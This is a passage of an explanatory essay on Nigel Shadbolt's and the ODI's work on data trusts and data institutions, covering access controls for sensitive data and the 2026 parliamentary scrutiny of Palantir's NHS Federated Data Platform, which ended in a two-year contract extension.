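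Publishers can instead close their sites, but this has drawbacks too. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, warn of a "rapid decline of the AI data commons". Closing sites this late could also protect the companies that prompted the closures. They still have the copies they scraped while the sites were open, whereas a university that starts today has to ask permission.

The best reply to the objection is that governed access differs from unrestricted release. Scrapers can't copy records that stay inside a system like OpenSAFELY, and a steward can let a company use data on condition that outsiders may examine the resulting model. This works for data to which access is still restricted, but does little for the novels, photographs and forum posts that developers have already copied. A steward can't impose conditions on a company that doesn't need its permission.

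The Open Data Institute (ODI) has acknowledged the problem. It announced that a 2026 webinar with Shadbolt would cover the threat that scraping poses to the web's shared resources, and how the case for open data holds up when others can exploit that openness. These are the institute's questions, and they don't reveal his answers. For a second webinar, *Sir Nigel Shadbolt in conversation*, set for 25 November 2026, the institute promised only "the critical issues shaping data and AI today".

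### Why would the holder of valuable data agree?

Suppose a delivery company earns £5 million a year from its traffic records because no rival has them. If it shared them, they would be worth £20 million a year to councils, hospitals and other firms. The country would be £15 million a year better off overall, but the company would lose £5 million a year, so it would refuse even if a steward could make the sharing safe, fair and well documented.

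The Aapti Institute and ODI attribute data hoarding to "misperceptions" about the value of data or the risks of sharing it. In those cases, advice and a few good examples may be enough to persuade an organisation to share. The delivery company, however, has no such misperceptions. It will share only if someone pays it more than £5 million or the law obliges it to. Shadbolt had noticed in 2019 that worries about security and commercial sensitivity were slowing progress, and a trust is better suited to addressing security than commercial sensitivity.

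When Metcalfe asked whether the mixed progress called for intervention, Shadbolt said it was "about aligning incentives". He gave the example of the pandemic, when researchers were allowed to mine scientific publications that had been off limits and gained what he called really great insights. Science is a favourable case because researchers gain from each other's results and refusing to share in an emergency is embarrassing, whereas the delivery company has neither reason to share.

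Payment has become more promising, partly because of a data shortage that Shadbolt described to the Royal Academy of Engineering. AI developers have used so much of the available material that it is unclear what they should train on next, and data generated by other AI systems may be too derivative to help. Holders of fresh, reliable data can therefore charge a good price, and a steward could collect the fees and pass them on. But a developer may pay even more for exclusive use, in which case the shortage makes it more profitable to keep data from others.

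Shadbolt was cautious about using the law in 2023, preferring Britain's tradition of regulating particular harms to broad rules written in advance. He did suggest one narrow rule, that phone apps should not encrypt the destination of the data they send unless there is an overriding security reason. This would let outsiders see where personal data goes, but it would not oblige anyone to share it. His 2022 article contains a stronger precedent for requiring sharing. It lists the movement of banking data between institutions among the successes of openness, and Britain's largest banks took part because the Competition and Markets Authority ordered them to.

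He also told MPs that the government could learn from other countries how to buy AI systems, and that it should make the process transparent. A health service buying diagnostic software could go further and make outside scrutiny a condition of the sale, but it would have no such leverage over a company that doesn't need its business.

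## How have he and the ODI applied the idea to AI training data and NHS records?

After the 2019 pilots, the ODI worked on data institutions in general and treated the data trust as one type among several. Its lawyers had advised against using trust law. According to the ODI's *Increase access to data while maintaining trust*, its research that spring had also found that data clubs, cooperatives and other models could widen access without losing people's trust.

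The wider term "data institution" covers work that doesn't need a trustee. The ODI includes organisations that grant access to sensitive data under conditions, combine data from several contributors, publish open datasets, or maintain standards for a whole sector. An organisation that keeps a register of company numbers, for instance, mainly has to keep it accurate and seldom has to choose between conflicting interests. The ODI's *What are data institutions and why are they important* describes national mapping agencies and archives as perhaps the oldest data institutions, and some have done this work for hundreds of years.

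The projects that the Aapti Institute and ODI reviewed in 2021 typically performed four or five of the six core functions of a data trust. The clearest gap between theory and practice was in the role of trustees, which Hardinges had thought set data trusts apart. The wider term "data institution" therefore describes existing organisations better, but it gives patients less assurance. A national archive and a company that runs a marketplace for data can both be data institutions, so patients who hear that one holds their records would have to look at its rules on access to find out whose interests it serves.

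### Eighteen ways to control access

In September 2021 the ODI published a list of 18 such rules and tools, which Shadbolt cited to MPs in 2026. The ODI's *How do data institutions facilitate safe access to sensitive data?* sorts them by whether they control who gets access, to what data, how, or for what purpose. It builds on the Five Safes, a framework for giving researchers access to government data, and extends it to other users and purposes.

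| What the steward controls | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Who gets access, and what for | Registration, detailed application, internal review, external review, audit, training, contract, pricing |
| What data they get | Modified data, unmodified data, insights only, individual records, aggregated records |
| How they reach it | Direct transfer, data stream, web interface, secure virtual research environment, secure physical research environment |

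UK Biobank used several of these together. As of July 2021, researchers who wanted its data registered with a CV, a list of publications and details of any complaints from the previous three years. Once staff had confirmed that they were genuine researchers, applicants requested particular data, explained their methods, wrote a summary for lay readers and paid a fee towards the cost of supplying the data. Staff reviewed each application, and a sub-committee also considered it if the research was potentially contentious or involved contacting participants again. Researchers then signed an agreement. The records covered individual participants without identifying them.

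A steward that hands over a copy of its data has fewer ways to check how the copy is used. UK Biobank was therefore planning to move by 2022 to a trusted research environment, which the ODI calls a secure virtual research environment. The six hospitals in the earlier example could let a university train its lung model inside one. The steward would then need to examine the model before releasing it, because a model can retain details of the scans used to train it. After the release, the steward would depend largely on its contract with the university to stop an insurer from using the model.

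Most of the 18 mechanisms on the ODI's list leave the decision with the institution, so one could adopt most of them without answering to anyone outside it. The exception is external review, as at the SAIL Databank, where an independent panel that includes medical associations, health boards and members of the public reviews proposals to use the data.

### Preparing public data for AI

The ODI's most recent programme on AI concerns governments more than AI companies. In September 2026 it launched Data Foundations for AI in New York with the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data. *The infrastructure we can't afford to overlook in the race for AI*, which the ODI published on 6 October, argues that governments are moving quickly to explore AI in public services but will struggle to benefit without good data, common standards, skilled staff and effective governance.

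People at the launch thought the ODI should broaden its definition of those foundations to include the relationships and procedures through which citizens, especially marginalised ones, can shape decisions about data. The ODI calls this "community infrastructure" and has not yet decided how explicitly to include it in the programme. It also warns that communities disagree among themselves and that consultation should not hold up every decision.

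Suppose a health ministry wants to train a model on hospital records to predict which patients will miss appointments, and a patients' group fears that clinics will give worse slots to the patients it flags. The ODI wants participation to have a real influence on such decisions, but it leaves them with the government. A bottom-up data trust would go further, because its trustee could withhold the members' data where the law allowed. At the launch, Ghana's Government Statistician, Alhassan Iddrisu, asked what better data would enable, for example in healthcare or food security. British MPs had been asking much the same about a data system in the National Health Service (NHS).

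### The NHS platform and the problem of leaving it

The NHS Federated Data Platform connects data that NHS organisations in England keep in separate systems. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, gives the example of scheduling an operation. Staff may have to check several systems to find out what the patient needs and which operating theatres are free. The platform shows the information from these systems together, without copying all of it into one central database. Each NHS trust (a body that runs hospitals or other services, unrelated to data trusts) has its own version, as does each integrated care board, which plans services for an area. NHS England runs a national version.

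NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a consortium led by Palantir, an American data company that also does military work. The deal was worth up to £330 million over seven years, but it committed the NHS only to the first three, which end in March 2027. Critics objected to Palantir's activities and values. They also feared lock-in, where changing supplier would be so costly or disruptive that the NHS would stay with Palantir even if it wanted to leave.

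A common data format makes it easier to change supplier. One hospital may write 3 April as 03/04 and another as 04-03, or one may count a bed as free when the patient leaves and another only after cleaning. The NHS's "canonical data model" sets one way to represent such things, so a new supplier would not have to learn every hospital's habits. But hospitals also build screens and routines with the current supplier's tools. Matt Hennessy, chief data officer for NHS Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault, where an NHS organisation can take the contents of its deposit box to another bank but has to leave behind some of the tools it used to build them. He thought the organisations that previously had little technology were the ones benefiting, and also the ones most at risk of lock-in.

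### What did Shadbolt tell MPs?

Shadbolt, Hennessy and Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, gave evidence to the Health and Social Care Committee on 16 June 2026. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), shows that Shadbolt supported federation and thought nobody could reasonably oppose bringing the NHS's separate data together. His doubts were about competition. Palantir's framework includes a "solution exchange" for applications, but he did not think it yet let a rival firm challenge, for example, the platform's cancer tool.

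Shadbolt was most concerned with who owns the data model. Palantir organises NHS data with what it calls an ontology, a set of terms and the relationships between them, such as which patient occupies which bed. He said this was not unique intellectual property, and that medicine has its own agreed standards. The difficulty is that NHS experts supplied much of the knowledge, while Palantir's engineers fitted it to the company's format. He advised the MPs to make sure that the model contained none of a supplier's property, whatever happened in any new tender, and to get warranties to that effect. When the chair, Layla Moran, asked for one final point, he said the model should be "genuinely clean, open and maintained".

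An open model would still not capture everything of value. Shadbolt expected Palantir to have learned a great deal about how hospitals work and which questions they use their data to answer. He wanted the NHS to find a way to keep some of that knowledge, since taxpayers had paid for it.

The MP Ben Coleman asked Shadbolt how confident he was, from one to ten, that British companies could replace the platform if ministers decided in December to end the contract. Shadbolt gave no number and said "Fully sovereign is a stretch". He did not think Britain lacked the talent. He thought the public sector and British firms should be able to build an equivalent, given open standards, effective governance and proper investment, but they would probably need a consortium, and that would take time to form. Even Greater Manchester's system, which he cited as proof of what was possible, is not entirely British.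 Hennessy was more optimistic and thought Palantir could still be replaced by March 2027, depending on what exactly the NHS wanted to buy. Shadbolt did not recommend either ending or extending the contract.

He treated medical research as a separate matter. Researchers studying patterns of disease usually do not need to know who the patients are, unlike someone booking an operation. For research, he again pointed to OpenSAFELY, and he hoped the NHS would eventually combine such trusted research environments with its everyday systems. When the MP Martin Wrigley asked whether the platform was designed to supply research data, Shadbolt replied that he would want much stronger rules before anyone treated it that way, which Wrigley took as a no.

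### Who checks the people with access?

Shadbolt told the Health and Social Care Committee that whoever designs a data system must build in protection against future misuse. "It is not enough to rely on intent or goodwill," he said, before citing the ODI's 18 mechanisms.

At the hearing, Wrigley said that NHS England had stopped requiring permission for each project from engineers who move data into the national version, and that Palantir's engineers could see identifiable data there whenever they wanted. Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister for health innovation, denied that access was unlimited. She said it was time-limited and audited, and that everyone who had it needed a legitimate purpose. NHS England's mistake was in its data protection impact assessment, which had mentioned NHS staff when it should have referred to all authorised users and support staff.

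Wrigley then asked who ran the audit. Ayub Bhayat, NHS England's director of data and analytics, said a separate team within NHS England did, and that outside contractors had to renew their access every three months. These are real controls, and several are on the ODI's list. But NHS England commissions the platform, runs its national version, grants access to it and audits that access. Nobody in this arrangement has the independence the ODI wanted from a data trust. An outside panel like SAIL's would add some independence without creating a trust.

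### The minister's defence

Gill argued that the platform should be judged by what it does for patients. She told the Health and Social Care Committee that it was live in 139 trusts and had helped 100,000 patients to have procedures. She said the NHS controlled the data, nobody was selling it, and it was stored in the UK. She also said the NHS had looked for British companies able to do the work before the tender but found none, and that it could not choose suppliers by political preference.

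She agreed with Shadbolt's principle on lock-in, saying that governments should never depend on a single supplier. They disagreed about how free the NHS already was to leave Palantir. Gill and Bhayat said the NHS owned the intellectual property and the data model and could transfer both. Shadbolt wanted the committee to confirm this. Wrigley, who had read the contract, said it gave "know-how" entirely to Palantir. The hearing ended before the MPs could resolve the point, and Moran said she would put it to the minister in writing.

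Rob Thompson, the department's chief digital officer, said that replacing a system of this kind takes one to three years, and that the NHS would have to stop developing the old platform while the new one caught up. Leaving could therefore be difficult even if the NHS owned everything it needed.

The evidence of benefits was weaker than Gill suggested. Scobie said that nobody knew what would have happened without the platform. Hennessy explained that the platform can shorten a waiting list by removing people who have died or already been treated, which does not speed up care for those who remain. NHS England later stated on its website that it could not "draw conclusions about cause and effect", according to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026). The same caution applies to the critics' figures. The campaign group Foxglove found that about 30%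 of hospitals using the platform's scheduling tools were carrying out fewer procedures than before, but this is also only a before-and-after comparison.

### From the committee's letter to the government's decision

On 9 July the committee published a letter urging the government to drop both Palantir and the platform when the first term ended, citing mistrust among patients and doctors, contested benefits and the existence of alternatives. The MPs' conclusion went well beyond Shadbolt's evidence. Another Commons committee had already called in June for an in-house or British replacement, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026).

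Tom Bartlett, who had led work on the platform at NHS England, rejected the letter. In Computer Weekly's *MPs call on NHS to scrap Palantir and its Federated Data Platform*, he objected that a leading opponent of Palantir had sat with the committee and that the first three witnesses were "not close" to the platform. He had a point about the witnesses, since Shadbolt referred the MPs to the government when they asked why it had chosen Palantir. Bartlett also said that the MPs had failed to explore whether anyone could replace Palantir in time. But according to the transcript, Coleman repeatedly asked Bhayat that question, and Bhayat said he did not yet have an answer.

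By September, the government accepted that public mistrust of Palantir was making patients less willing to share their records, as James Frith, Gill's successor, told the committee. About 60,000 more people had opted out in four months, according to The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*. That is far fewer than after the GP records plan of 2021, but it fits a warning the ODI drew from that episode. In *Written evidence submitted by The Open Data Institute (DDA0042)*, the ODI argued that measures which make more data available at first, but damage public trust, reduce the benefits of data in the longer term. In a more hopeful case, Hennessy said Greater Manchester's own system included GP and social care records because the area had spent a long time winning public support.

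On 16 November 2026 Frith announced that the government would extend Palantir's contract by two years. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that the search for a new contract will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. The tender will emphasise open standards and systems that work together. Foreign companies may bid, but Frith did not say whether Palantir could.

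A review given to ministers had found that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). Foxglove disputed the premise. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, points out that the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after the contract ends. If so, the NHS could have ended the contract in March 2027 and kept the service running until March 2029, which is also when the extension runs out. The extension keeps the full service under development and, unlike ending the contract, does not commit the government to leaving Palantir.

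The new timetable is tight. If the 18 months cover only choosing a supplier, a search that starts in July 2027 will finish in January 2029, leaving about three months to move the hospitals across. A search that starts in December 2027 will finish after the extension expires. The government would then need Palantir's exit support or a further extension, and NHS England's *Contract explainer* shows that the contract allows two more extensions of a year each, to March 2031. The final report of Imperial College London's independent evaluation of the platform is not due until 2029, so the NHS will have to write the tender without it. The tender could still include the warranty Shadbolt asked for, that the data model contains nothing belonging to a supplier.
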